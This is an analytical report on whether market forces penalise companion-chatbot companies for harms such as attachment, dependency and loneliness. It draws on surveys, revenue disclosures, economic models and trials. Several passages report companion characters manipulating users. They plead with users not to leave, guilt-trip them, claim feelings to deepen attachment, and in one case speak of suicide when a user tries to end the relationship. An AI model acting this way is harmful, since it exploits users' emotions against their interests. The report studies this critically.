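# Why harms of companion chatbots to vulnerable users evade market feedback

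## Companion chatbots and how markets punish bad products

Some people who grow attached to a chatbot are harmed by the attachment. Critics of the industry argue that the companies selling these chatbots will not lose enough business over this harm to make them change. The user often approves of the attachment, and the harm falls on minors, families and the user later on.

Defenders of the market answer that users judge their own good well enough, and that when they don't, a bad reputation will still hurt the company, and app stores and advertisers will punish it. Whether they are right depends on what companion chatbots are, who pays for them, and what normally has to happen before a company loses money by doing harm.

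### What counts as a companion chatbot

A companion chatbot is a chatbot designed or used for a continuing emotional relationship, as a friend, confidant or partner. This definition includes both products designed for such relationships and products designed for other purposes that people use in this way.

Dedicated companion apps sell a relationship with a chatbot. Replika offers each user a single virtual friend or partner, while Character.AI, Chai and Talkie offer many characters. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude sell help with work, study and errands, but some users also confide in them or come to treat them as friends.

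JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology, reserves the term "companion chatbot" for products that companies market for emotional support or social interaction. It concludes that distinguishing these products from general assistants is of little use to lawmakers, because the risks come from the underlying language models and from design features that both kinds share. That seems right about where risk can arise, but less right about how much risk each kind poses. The report itself cites a study in which general assistants responded appropriately to adolescents in a mental health emergency more than 80% of the time, compared with 22% for companion products.

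The distinction also matters for market feedback because a company that sells only companionship depends on users' attachment for all its revenue, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also sells to businesses.

### How many adults use them

Estimates run from 4% of adults to about a third, and much of the spread comes from the wording of the question.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. (JCOTS gives a combined figure of 14%, apparently by adding the two, which would count anyone in both groups twice.) Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's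 *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). Teenagers use chatbots more than adults do.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) reports a much larger number, classing 27% of US internet-using adults as "AI companion users" in May 2026. This group included anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. One purpose was to amuse or entertain themselves, which two thirds of the group had done. Only 20% of the group had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. Those shares are about 5% and 2% of internet-using adults, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship.

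Even within that one survey, the answers depend on the wording. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 31% of these users said yes when asked whether they consider their chatbot a friend. Only 17% described it as "somewhat like a friend or confidante" when they could also choose "just a tool" or "mostly a tool" with some friendly conversation.

Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of US adults have tried a companion app and 8% use one frequently. These figures are hard to reconcile with the other surveys if "app" means a dedicated companion app. Rainie and Husser found that only 27% of online adults were companion users, and just 8% of those users had opened Character.AI in the past six months. Many of Verasight's respondents were probably thinking of ChatGPT.

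*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults in Britain, a sample matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

Mild forms of this habit are common, but perhaps only one US adult in 25 specifically seeks company from a chatbot, which is still some ten million people. Most of this use happens on general assistants. In the British sample, 68% of those who sought support or company from AI used a general assistant and 5% used a dedicated product. In the American sample, 54% named ChatGPT as the chatbot they use most, and 1% named Character.AI.

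### Who pays

Companies earn money from companion chatbots in three ways.

Subscribers pay a flat fee, usually monthly. Character.AI's subscription cost $9.99 a month in 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, and bought faster replies and voice calls with characters. Replika relies more heavily on subscriptions, according to Sacra's *Character.AI unit economics mismatch*. Small apps also sell subscriptions, but more aggressively. Noé Campo, who built the app Seewa AI on his own, described his methods in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). Free users get ten messages a day and must pay $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more. They can design a character's looks for free, but are asked to pay when they press "create".

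With in-app purchases, the user pays for individual items. KrASIA's *Talkie's global traction puts MiniMax in AI's top tier, but risks loom* describes how Talkie sells companion "cards" through a gacha system, a paid lottery in which buyers don't know which card they will get.

Advertisers pay to reach users, so a chatbot company can earn money from people who pay it nothing. Character.AI has shown ads to its free users and sold them two ways to avoid the ads, a subscription or passes bought with an in-app currency called Charms (PiunikaWeb, 2026). General assistants are also moving toward advertising. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT (Fortune, 2026).

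Few companion companies publish accounts, but the Chinese company MiniMax, which owns Talkie and its Chinese twin Xingye, had to disclose its figures in the draft prospectus for its Hong Kong listing. They show how the mix can shift (in millions of US dollars):

| Source of Talkie/Xingye revenue | Who pays | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Advertisers | 0 | 14.6 | 11.2 |
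| Subscriptions | Users | 0.6 | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| In-app purchases | Users | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Total | | 0.8 | 19.5 | 18.8 |

Advertisers supplied three quarters of the revenue in 2024 and 60% in the first nine months of 2025. KrASIA's description of Talkie as earning mainly from subscriptions and purchases fits only 2023. In the first nine months of 2025, the apps averaged about 20 million monthly users, and 1.39 million people paid, roughly one for every fourteen monthly users. The average payer spent a little over $5.

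The three methods create slightly different incentives. MiniMax books most advertising revenue when a user views or clicks an ad, so engagement (how often and how long people use a product) produces revenue more or less directly. A subscriber who talks for four hours a day pays no more than one who talks for ten minutes, but costs more to serve, because running the models for users made up 93% of MiniMax's cost of sales in those nine months. Long sessions therefore help a subscription business only insofar as they lead users to hit the free limit, pay, and not cancel.

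Developers still seem to treat high engagement as a good sign. Minh Luong, who built the platform OpenCharacter and has since sold it, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that the impetus is to "just maximise engagement". His average user spent about 30 minutes a day on the platform, and the top 1% spent three to four hours. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) credits higher engagement and a greater willingness to pay for the doubling of its consumer revenue to $42.6 million. That total includes revenue from a video generator, and the announcement gives no separate figure for Talkie.

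The person who uses a companion chatbot, the person who pays for it and the person it harms may be three different people. A lonely adult with a subscription may be all three. When a fifteen-year-old talks to a character on a free app, an advertiser pays, and if the child stops sleeping or stops talking at dinner, the parents are harmed too.

### How a market punishes a bad product

Suppose a bakery starts selling stale bread. Its customers notice at breakfast, know which bakery sold it, and go to another one the next morning. The baker sees sales fall and either bakes fresh bread or closes, without an inspector or newspaper having to get involved.

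In this report, market feedback means any loss of sales, funding, distribution or advertising that a company suffers because its product does harm. The baker faced direct feedback, which comes from a product's own users when they leave, pay less or complain. That feedback worked because five conditions held, each of which can fail for a companion chatbot.

1. The buyer bears the harm. Whoever buys the loaf usually eats it. On a free app the buyer, strictly speaking, is the advertiser, who suffers nothing if a user comes to grief.
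2. The buyer notices the harm in time. Stale bread gives itself away at the first bite. Attachment to a chatbot builds over weeks or months, and a circle of friends can take years to thin out.
3. The buyer traces the harm to the product. Someone who feels lonelier after a year of nightly chats could blame the chats. They could as easily blame the divorce that came before them, and they might be right. Researchers have the same trouble: JCOTS found little evidence so far that establishes, for whole populations, which design features cause which harms.
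4. The buyer can leave cheaply. In money this condition mostly holds, since the user forfeits a month's fee at worst on a monthly plan. But the user also gives up the companion, along with whatever it has stored about their life, and some companies work on that reluctance. Campo's system automatically emails users who have been silent for several days, with lines such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"
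5. The buyer has something better to go to. Rival apps are plentiful. For the departure to punish harm, though, the alternative has to be less harmful, and it may not be. After Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats with its characters, Dennis Colley, who runs a smaller app called HereHaven, told the Bureau that people were leaving and that he was trying to capitalise on it. Those users were punishing caution.

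All five conditions are matters of degree, and few products meet them as fully as bread does. If the second or third is weak, the punishment comes later or is milder. A weak first condition is more serious, because a buyer who bears none of the harm has no reason to react except concern for someone else.

Companies also get indirect feedback from others they depend on, such as investors, app stores and advertisers. A supermarket that drops a baker's bread after complaints can hurt the baker more than any single customer can, even if the supermarket's managers have never tasted the bread.

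Companion companies are exposed to indirect feedback. MiniMax took in $53 million across all its products in the first nine months of 2025 and lost $186 million even by its own adjusted measure, so it needed investors' money to keep operating. It also paid $2.4 million in commission to the platforms that distribute its products, any of which could in principle remove an app. Indirect feedback can therefore work even when all five conditions fail for the user, but only if the investor or advertiser hears of the harm and expects to lose something by staying.

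### Costs that the buyer leaves out

Economists have names for two kinds of cost that direct feedback tends to miss.

A negative externality is a harm to someone who neither bought nor sold the product. If a man spends his evenings confiding in a chatbot and no longer talks to his wife, his use of it harms her. He may be content and renew his subscription even if he correctly weighs every effect on himself. Meetali Jain, whose organisation Tech Justice Law represents people suing chatbot companies, told the Bureau that it had heard from hundreds of people and families about harms, including withdrawal from real-life relationships.

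An internality is a harm that people do to their later selves and don't take into account when they choose. An experiment by Kirk and colleagues suggests how one might arise. Participants talked with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made some versions of the model relationship-seeking, so that they showed warmth, claimed to have feelings and invited closeness, and made others cold and formal. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who talked with those versions reported more sadness when conversations ended, by about 6 points over the month, and their sadness grew faster than that of the other participants.

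Psychologists describe this as a split between liking and wanting, in which the pleasure of an experience fades but the desire to repeat it does not. Someone who signs up because they enjoyed the first session has overestimated how much they will enjoy later ones and overlooked how much they will want to return. The effects were small, and the participants had not chosen their chatbot or paid for it. The month did not measurably damage their mental or social health, but it brought no discernible benefit either. The downside shown was modest, in that participants spent some time on, and felt some longing for, something that pleased them less than it had at first. Critics and defenders of the market disagree about whether heavier users lose more than that, and whether anyone but the user is entitled to call it a mistake.

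## The case that market feedback fails

The critics' case against companion chatbots needs three premises, none of which assumes that users are foolish or companies are wicked. Each premise removes a condition that let customers punish the bakery for selling stale bread.

1. Attachment raises revenue. Attached users stay longer, come back more often and pay more readily. They also find it painful to go, so they can't leave cheaply. And because a company that lets its users go easily earns less, safer rivals will tend to be small or short of money, and buyers may have nothing better to go to.
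2. The user approves of the attachment. People who are glad of a companion aren't on the watch for harm, so they notice it late. If they do grow lonelier, they are unlikely to blame the chatbot that consoled them.
3. The costs fall on people who don't buy the product, or on the user later. Whoever decides tonight whether to renew therefore bears little of the harm.

A company can therefore lose nothing from a harm that everyone can see. A user's doctor or sister may be certain that the chatbot is harming the user, but they aren't customers, so they have no subscription to cancel.

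That conclusion covers only direct feedback. Critics who think the market as a whole fails must also argue that investors, app stores and advertisers won't punish the company hard enough. The punishment needed can be calculated, at least in a hypothetical case.

### How apps turn attachment into money

In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how companion apps make money. They chose five popular apps focused on simulated relationships (Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi) from a list of more than 130. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script to sign up for each app, try its free features, buy in-app currency and a subscription, and then cancel the subscription. Two researchers independently marked what they saw in each app after sign-up.

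Researchers recorded 276 "dark patterns" in five apps, meaning designs that steer a user's choices or information in ways that benefit the designer and harm the user, whether or not the designer intended it. Many were common in mobile apps, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. All five apps had their own in-app currency, which obscures how much users are spending and leaves small balances that tempt them back.

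Other patterns put the relationship itself to work:

- Linky, Paradot and Replika score the user's relationship with a character in levels, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy".
- Paradot announced that a character was forming memories. When the researcher clicked to see them, a pitch to upgrade appeared.
- Replika shows the companion's avatar behind its subscription screens, and the avatar reacts warmly when the user buys things for it.
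- Linky, Paradot and Replika give users in-app currency for opening the app each day.

The researchers also told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character pleaded with them to stay and said it valued their friendship, while Linky's and Replika's asked them to explain themselves. Four of the five apps gave no clear information about how to unsubscribe.

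Rauh and colleagues had no comparison group, so these counts can't show whether companion apps are worse than other products, such as mobile games. They saw only what a new user sees, and each farewell was a single message. They also didn't test whether anything they counted works on users.

Their search of 13,984 Google Play reviews is suggestive, though. The complaints they quote about payment concern high prices, subscriptions that are hard to cancel and paid features that never appeared. Direct feedback works here, on a harm the buyer feels at once. To find mentions of human-like behaviour, they had to include favourable reviews, because some users like it.

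De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that a chatbot's plea to stay can hold users through two separate motives. Attached users go to the companion for comfort, and when the character seems hurt or needy, they also want to look after it. Leaving then means both losing a source of comfort and abandoning something that appears to need them. Most of these apps earn money from engagement, so companies have a reason to design for both motives. De Freitas cites an audit of five major platforms, which found that all five used emotional pressure when users tried to end a chat. These tactics lengthened engagement in a sample of the general population. The further claim that caring for a chatbot crowds out caring for people is still a prediction.

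Users in longer relationships face the same pressure. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot at around 18 to 25, and collected chat excerpts from most of them. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another participant tried to give up the app Kindroid and went back, largely because its moving avatars seemed alive. A third had to swear repeatedly that she loved her companion, which kept saying it didn't believe her.

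But clinging can also drive customers away. One participant's companion spoke of suicide when she tried to end the relationship, which frightened her and left her wary of trying an AI relationship again. Another user had created that character, based on a figure in a novel, so the company may not have planned the behaviour. Chen and Hiniker blame the profit motive for the overall pattern, which is plausible, but interviews with users can't establish what a company intended. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) more cautiously concludes that the incentive to maximise engagement "appears" to cause several traits, including the lack of a natural end to the relationship and a tendency to make users feel protective of the companion.

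In *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, a study based on interviews with long-term users, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) argue that companion platforms sell continuity. Users must keep paying to keep the relationship, they argue, so the platform earns its money from users' reliance. This describes Replika well but Talkie less well, because most of Talkie's revenue came from advertisers. However, advertisers also pay only for users who come back.

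### When companies do listen to users

Feedback can push a company the wrong way if the users who complain loudest are the most attached ones. Peoples and Blumenthal-Barby (2026) raise this worry in *Dual Public Health and Regulatory Dilemmas of "Relational" Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper in *NEJM AI*. They define relational AI as AI designed to simulate emotional support, companionship or intimacy. They expect it to do considerable good and see possible therapeutic uses. Based on recent studies and emerging cases, they also list dependency, reinforced delusions, addictive behaviour and encouragement of self-harm as possible risks.

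Their argument is about incentives. Companies are under growing pressure to keep users engaged, and keeping them engaged often involves resisting regulation, so what is good for the company in the market can be bad for public health. Peoples and Blumenthal-Barby want research on how common these attachments are and what they do to people, advice from doctors to patients, protections for the young, and forms of accountability "insulated from market forces". (Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* likewise treats the matter as a health problem.)

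In an interview with Harrison Dupré for *Doctors Warn That AI Companions Are Dangerous*, Peoples, an emergency physician, explained what had prompted the paper. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a warm and flattering model, with the cooler GPT-5. Attached users protested in distress, and the company quickly changed course. Peoples said that companies that regulate themselves answer mostly to their customers. If many of those customers are emotionally dependent, their dependence influences what the company does. Peoples added that no company wants to be the first to give up an advantage, so rules would have to bind all companies equally.

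A defender of the market could reply that a company should restore a product its customers want. The *NEJM AI* paper can't settle that, because it argues from incentives and doesn't measure how many protesters their attachment left worse off.

### An invented example

The following invented figures show how a company and its customer can agree on a design that is worse for society as a whole.

In a simple example, a companion app charges $10 a month, and serving a user costs the company nothing. The company can choose a mild design or a clinging one. The mild design is pleasant company and lets users drift away. A month of it is worth $12 to the user, who stays for six months. The clinging design sends pleading, flattering and sulky messages. A month of it feels worth $15 to the user, who stays for twelve months. But it also causes harm equivalent to $72 to the user later, for example through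 lost sleep and neglected friends, and $48 to the user's family.

| Per user, in dollars | Mild design | Clinging design |
|---|---|---|
| Company's revenue | 60 | 120 |
| User's gain, as the user feels it | 12 | 60 |
| Later self's loss | 0 | −72 |
| Family's loss | 0 | −48 |
| Total | 72 | 60 |

The user's felt gain is what the months of use seem worth minus what they cost, which comes to $12 for the mild design (6 months at $2) and $60 for the clinging one (12 months at $5). The company and the user both prefer the clinging design, because the company earns twice as much from it and the user feels five times the gain. But after the later loss is counted, the clinging design leaves the user $12 worse off than having no app.

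If this user foresees half of the later loss, $36, they still expect to gain $24 from the clinging design and so still pick it over the mild one. They would have to foresee more than two thirds of the loss to pick the mild design.

The clinging design also comes out worse in the example only when both losses are counted. Without the family's loss it would total $108, and without the later self's loss $132, both well above the mild design's $72. This is because the total counts the company's revenue as a benefit like any other. Someone who cares only about the user and the family would condemn the clinging design at much smaller losses.

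Direct feedback will never correct this company because its customer is pleased, but indirect feedback from investors, app stores and advertisers can. Designing the chatbot to cling to users brings in $60 more per user, so the company will drop that design only if it expects these groups' reactions to cost it more than $60 per user.

An expected cost is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If the company estimates a 10% chance of a scandal, the scandal must cost more than $600 per user, five times the $120 each user pays, to change its decision. If the company can lose at most that $120, the chance must be above 50%. A company that also worries about losing its place in an app store or future customers has more at stake, so a smaller chance would be enough.

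### Long stays and long sessions

Running the model costs money. If a month of use costs the company the same under both designs, the clinging design's advantage shrinks but doesn't disappear. When that cost is $2, the company makes $48 from a user of the mild design and $96 from a user of the clinging one, so the threshold falls from $60 to $48. It reaches zero only when serving a user costs as much as the subscription brings in.

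However, a clinging design may lengthen users' sessions as well as the time they stay with the service, and then it matters whether users or advertisers pay. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an hour of chat costs 20 cents to serve and that a user of the mild design chats for ten hours a month. One company charges the flat $10. Another charges nothing and earns 50 cents an hour from advertisers.

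| Design | Months | Hours a month | Profit from subscription | Profit from advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 6 | 10 | $48 | $18 |
| Longer sessions only | 6 | 30 | $24 | $54 |
| Longer stay only | 12 | 10 | $96 | $36 |
| Longer sessions and longer stay | 12 | 30 | $48 | $108 |

The subscription company's profit doubles when users stay twice as long and halves when they talk three times as much. Its most profitable customers are therefore those who are too attached to cancel but rarely chat, like gym members who seldom go. Both changes raise the advertising company's profit, and together they multiply it by six.

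The contrast between subscriptions and advertising is less clear in real businesses, some of which, for instance, cap free messages so that heavy users subscribe. Advertising rewards long sessions only if an hour of use brings in more ad revenue than it costs to serve. The incentive also depends on how the ads appear. Rauh and colleagues found that HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad that users can't skip every time they open a chat. That rewards frequent visits more than long ones.

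### Why competition need not protect buyers

In the example, a rival that offered the mild design would win nobody, because users feel better off with the clinging one. Economists have studied the general problem of firms competing for buyers who misjudge their own self-control.

Suppose a woman planning her week on Sunday knows that an extra hour with her companion chatbot on Wednesday night would give her 10 units of pleasure and cause 14 units of tiredness on Thursday. On Sunday both are in the future, so she weighs them equally and decides to stop early. On Wednesday night the pleasure is immediate but the tiredness is not, so she multiplies the tiredness by a factor that economists call β. If her β is 0.6, the tiredness counts for only 8.4 units, less than the pleasure, and she stays up.

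Her response depends on what she believes her β is, which economists write as β̂. If she believes it is 0.8, she expects the tiredness to count for 11.2, which is enough to stop her, so she sees no reason to pay for an app that would cut her off. Economists call a buyer sophisticated if her β̂ equals her β, and to some degree naive if her β̂ is higher.

Heidhues and Kőszegi (2008), in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, model such people in a market where lenders compete until none makes a profit. A sophisticated borrower does well there because any lender that offers her less than the best contract, judged by her own long-term preferences, loses her to one that offers it.

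That best contract doesn't last if the borrower is slightly naive, because a competitor can lend her a little more on the same easy terms and add an option to postpone repayment for a fee. She accepts the offer for its terms, sure that she won't need the option, and then uses it. Competition still drives profits down to zero, but lenders compete by improving the terms that attract her and use the fees to fund the improvement. She also borrows too much because she underestimates what the loan will cost. Even a tiny amount of naivety makes her distinctly worse off than a sophisticated borrower.

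Heidhues and Kőszegi adapt earlier models, including one by the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier that fits companion apps more closely. That model covers goods that people enjoy immediately but whose drawbacks come later. DellaVigna and Malmendier found that the most profitable contract for such goods prices use above cost, makes switching hard and delays charges, because naive buyers underestimate how much they will use the product and how long they will keep renewing. Free messages at the start, a subscription that renews automatically and a companion that the user loses on leaving are much like these terms.

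The credit results only partly apply to companion chatbots. The trap for borrowers is a penalty that jumps as soon as they fall behind, and a flat monthly fee has no such jump. Heidhues and Kőszegi propose simple pricing as the remedy for borrowers who are only moderately naive. It is a weaker remedy for companion chatbots, because the later harm is mostly lost time, sleep and friendships, which are not part of the listed price.

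One of their results supports the case for the market. As the share of buyers who know their own weaknesses rises, firms turn from exploiting naive buyers to serving these more sophisticated ones, and the naive buyers benefit too.

### How far people misjudge themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured addiction to social media in *Digital Addiction* (2021). They defined addiction as the combination of habit formation, in which using something today makes people want it more tomorrow, and a self-control problem, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

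To test for habit, researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the other participants, and over the next three weeks, 12 minutes a day less.

To test self-control, the researchers let another random group set daily limits that were hard to override. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the feature.

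Allcott and colleagues put these results into a model and estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure exceeds 22 minutes because use is habit-forming, so using too much today makes it harder to resist tomorrow. The exact number deserves little weight because the participants volunteered through adverts on Facebook and Instagram early in a pandemic, and applying it to chatbots would be a guess.

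The participants were only slightly naive, underestimating their future use by about 4%. This weakens the claim that users don't know what is happening to them, and it suggests that a company could make money by helping them limit their use. Some companies already sell app and website blockers. But the demand for limits in the experiment suggests that existing tools don't fully meet this need, and an app funded by advertising has little reason to meet it.

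People may be less able to predict how they will respond to companion chatbots. Harrison Dupré cites an MIT study of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, in which only about 6.5% reported having turned to chatbots for companionship in the first place. Someone who opens ChatGPT for help with a spreadsheet is unlikely to have considered that they might fall in love with it.

### The rational addict

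Becker and Murphy (1988) argue in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* that addicts do take their future selves into account. People know that using a good today will make them want it more tomorrow, but they weigh the later harm and decide that using it is still worthwhile. The theory also explains behaviour that looks irrational. For example, it implies that people end strong addictions by stopping abruptly, that addicts often binge, and that they respond more to lasting price changes than to temporary ones. Becker and Murphy also hold that anxiety and tension can bring on an addiction, so a bereaved man who talks to a chatbot every night may be making a reasonable choice during a difficult time.

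If they are right, regulation of an addictive good should depend only on the harm it does to other people, as Gruber and Kőszegi point out in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*. In the invented example, the $15 value that the user places on a month of the clinging design would already reflect the lost sleep, so the later self's $72 loss would not be subtracted again. The clinging design would then total $132 against the mild design's $72, even with the family's loss counted in full. On those figures, the critics' case depends on people failing to take their later selves into account.

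The theory of rational addiction has some support. Gruber and Kőszegi judged the earlier evidence for it very fragile, but in their own test smokers cut down after a state had announced a rise in cigarette tax and before it took effect. So smokers do look ahead, but they could still lack self-control, and two findings from the social media experiment are hard to reconcile with fully rational addicts.

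People who learned three weeks in advance that they would be paid to use their phones less had good reason to start early, because a weaker habit would make the money easier to earn. They correctly predicted that cutting down would have lasting effects. Yet in those three weeks they cut down by only 12% of what the model predicts for people who act on such knowledge. Many participants were also willing to pay for limits on their own phones, which would be useless to someone who reliably carries out plans.

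That is good evidence that people use some products more than they would like, but it doesn't show that the products leave them worse off. *Digital addiction*, by the same economists (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), estimates the loss from overuse of social media at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $80 a year, close to the $72 in the invented example. For the whole United States, the loss is about $20 billion a year, while estimates of what users gain from individual platforms, beyond anything they pay, range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion.

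The invented user's later loss is bigger than the gain they felt. If companion chatbots resemble social media, the typical user is better off with the clinging design than with no chatbot, though perhaps worse off than with a milder design. But users vary widely. According to Allcott and colleagues, self-control problems added less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that earns by the hour makes money from all of that extra use.

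## The case that market feedback works

Defenders of the market make two independent claims. The first is that adults who approve of a companion chatbot are usually right to, so if their attachment to the chatbot doesn't drive them away, the company may have done little that deserves punishment. The second is that indirect feedback will penalize a company for harm even when its users are happy.

The claims are slightly in tension, because if a product is good for its users, an investor or app store that punishes the company for it is making a mistake.

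### Approval as evidence

A lack of complaints about companion chatbots may mean that they serve their users well. Critics can overlook this possibility when they treat satisfaction as a reason users fail to notice harm. That reasoning alone would cast suspicion on anything people love, including novels, choirs and dogs, so critics need evidence of harm that doesn't depend on users being pleased.

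Users also know things about their lives that outsiders don't. A widower knows whether his evenings with a chatbot replace time with friends or time alone watching television.

Many users say that companion chatbots help them. For *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) collected 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika. About a fifth mentioned loneliness, and those reviews gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 for the rest. They acknowledge that lonely people may just be more generous reviewers. De Freitas also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The survey relied on users' own accounts, but if even a fraction of them are right, a company that made its chatbot colder to avoid a scandal could do serious damage that newspapers would not report.

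Some critics accept part of this. In Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026), the psychiatrist Frances and the writer Noorily say companion startups are in a "race to the bottom". But they also say the products can provide company for isolated and homebound people, help older adults, and let people with social anxiety or autism practice conversation.

### What the trials found

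De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments. In April 2023 they randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes chatting with an AI companion, chatting with a stranger, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with an AI that posed as a human. Loneliness fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale among those who talked to the AI companion, and by about the same among those who talked to a stranger. It didn't change significantly among those who watched YouTube, and it rose by 5 points among those who did nothing. The groups were small, with 54 people in the AI companion group.

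Participants felt less lonely after the chat than they had expected. The argument about self-control assumes that people use a product more than is good for them, but someone who wrongly expects a chatbot to be useless makes the opposite mistake and never tries it.

In a second experiment, 314 people completed a week of daily 15-minute chats. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. But the relief didn't build up over the week. Before each day's chat, they were about as lonely as a control group who had only filled in a questionnaire. Temporary relief can still be worth having, as it is with a painkiller. But a company can also profit from customers who need the same relief every day, so this result is consistent with both sides of the argument.

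Trials that looked for longer-lasting effects have found less benefit. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Replika had no significant overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. The month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues also found no discernible benefit.

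UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-year students. Some chatted daily with a supportive AI friend called Sam, some texted a student they didn't know, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting another student reduced loneliness, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam was no better than journaling for loneliness, but students were in a less negative mood after chatting than after journaling. De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly beforehand, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier chats.

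When that trial ended, students who had texted a person were the most likely to carry on, followed by those who had chatted with Sam and then those who had written in a journal. This supports the defenders' case, because it is the order one would expect if people can tell what is doing them good.

The clearest positive result comes from a product that is only partly a companion. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave an app called Flourish to some of 486 students for six weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. The app's chatbot coaches users and suggests activities, such as complimenting someone. Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster among those with the app, who also reported more positive feelings and a stronger sense of belonging. Depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes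 the app, and a third owns shares in it. The students on the waiting list also knew they weren't getting the app, which could have affected their answers.

*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a research review, finds stronger evidence of benefit for chatbots that deliver structured therapy than for companion chatbots, a pattern that Flourish fits.

Companions might still help people who have less company than students do. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the UBC trial, suggested that they could be valuable for isolated older adults. Two reviews of studies with older people leave this open:

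- Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, pooled ten studies and found that loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation. The figure compares people with themselves before and after, so it includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. The only study that used a large language model lacked the necessary data, so the figure describes robots, voice assistants and older chatbots.
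- Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, pooled eight randomised trials with 611 participants. Depression fell by a quarter of a standard deviation. Only three of the trials measured loneliness, and their results varied so much that they are compatible with a large benefit, no effect or a large harm. Most of the eight tested robots or computerised brain training.

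### People who chose their chatbot

The null results may not apply to people who choose to use companion chatbots, because the trials with students and online recruits mostly gave a chatbot to people who hadn't looked for one. More than a third of Guingrich and Graziano's participants were married or living with a partner. If people are good judges of what benefits them, those who seek out a companion should gain more than those randomly assigned one, so the average effect in these trials is weak evidence of how much seekers benefit.

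A better test is to take a chatbot away from people who chose it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Software blocked half of them from AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. The two-week group became less lonely by a tenth of a standard deviation relative to the one-day group, and saw more people in person. The difference persisted two weeks after the block ended among those who answered a follow-up survey. Some participants said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked the chatbot.

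So people can be content using something every day even though it makes them slightly lonelier. But the effect was small, and 84% of participants used ChatGPT most often for productivity. They may have thought the benefits were worth a little loneliness, or they may never have noticed it. The same experiment with people who had chosen a companion chatbot would test the defenders' claim much more directly.

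In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen to use Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up more intense or more personal use had slightly lower well-being at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being at the start. They also spent less time with other people, which accounted for most of the link. But the study wasn't an experiment, and the researchers measured later chatbot use, time with people and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell whether chatting led people to spend less time with friends or whether people who were losing friends chatted more.

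This evidence supports a modest version of the first claim, that many users get real short-term relief and the typical user suffers little harm. It doesn't show that users' approval reliably indicates lasting benefit.

### Who may overrule the user

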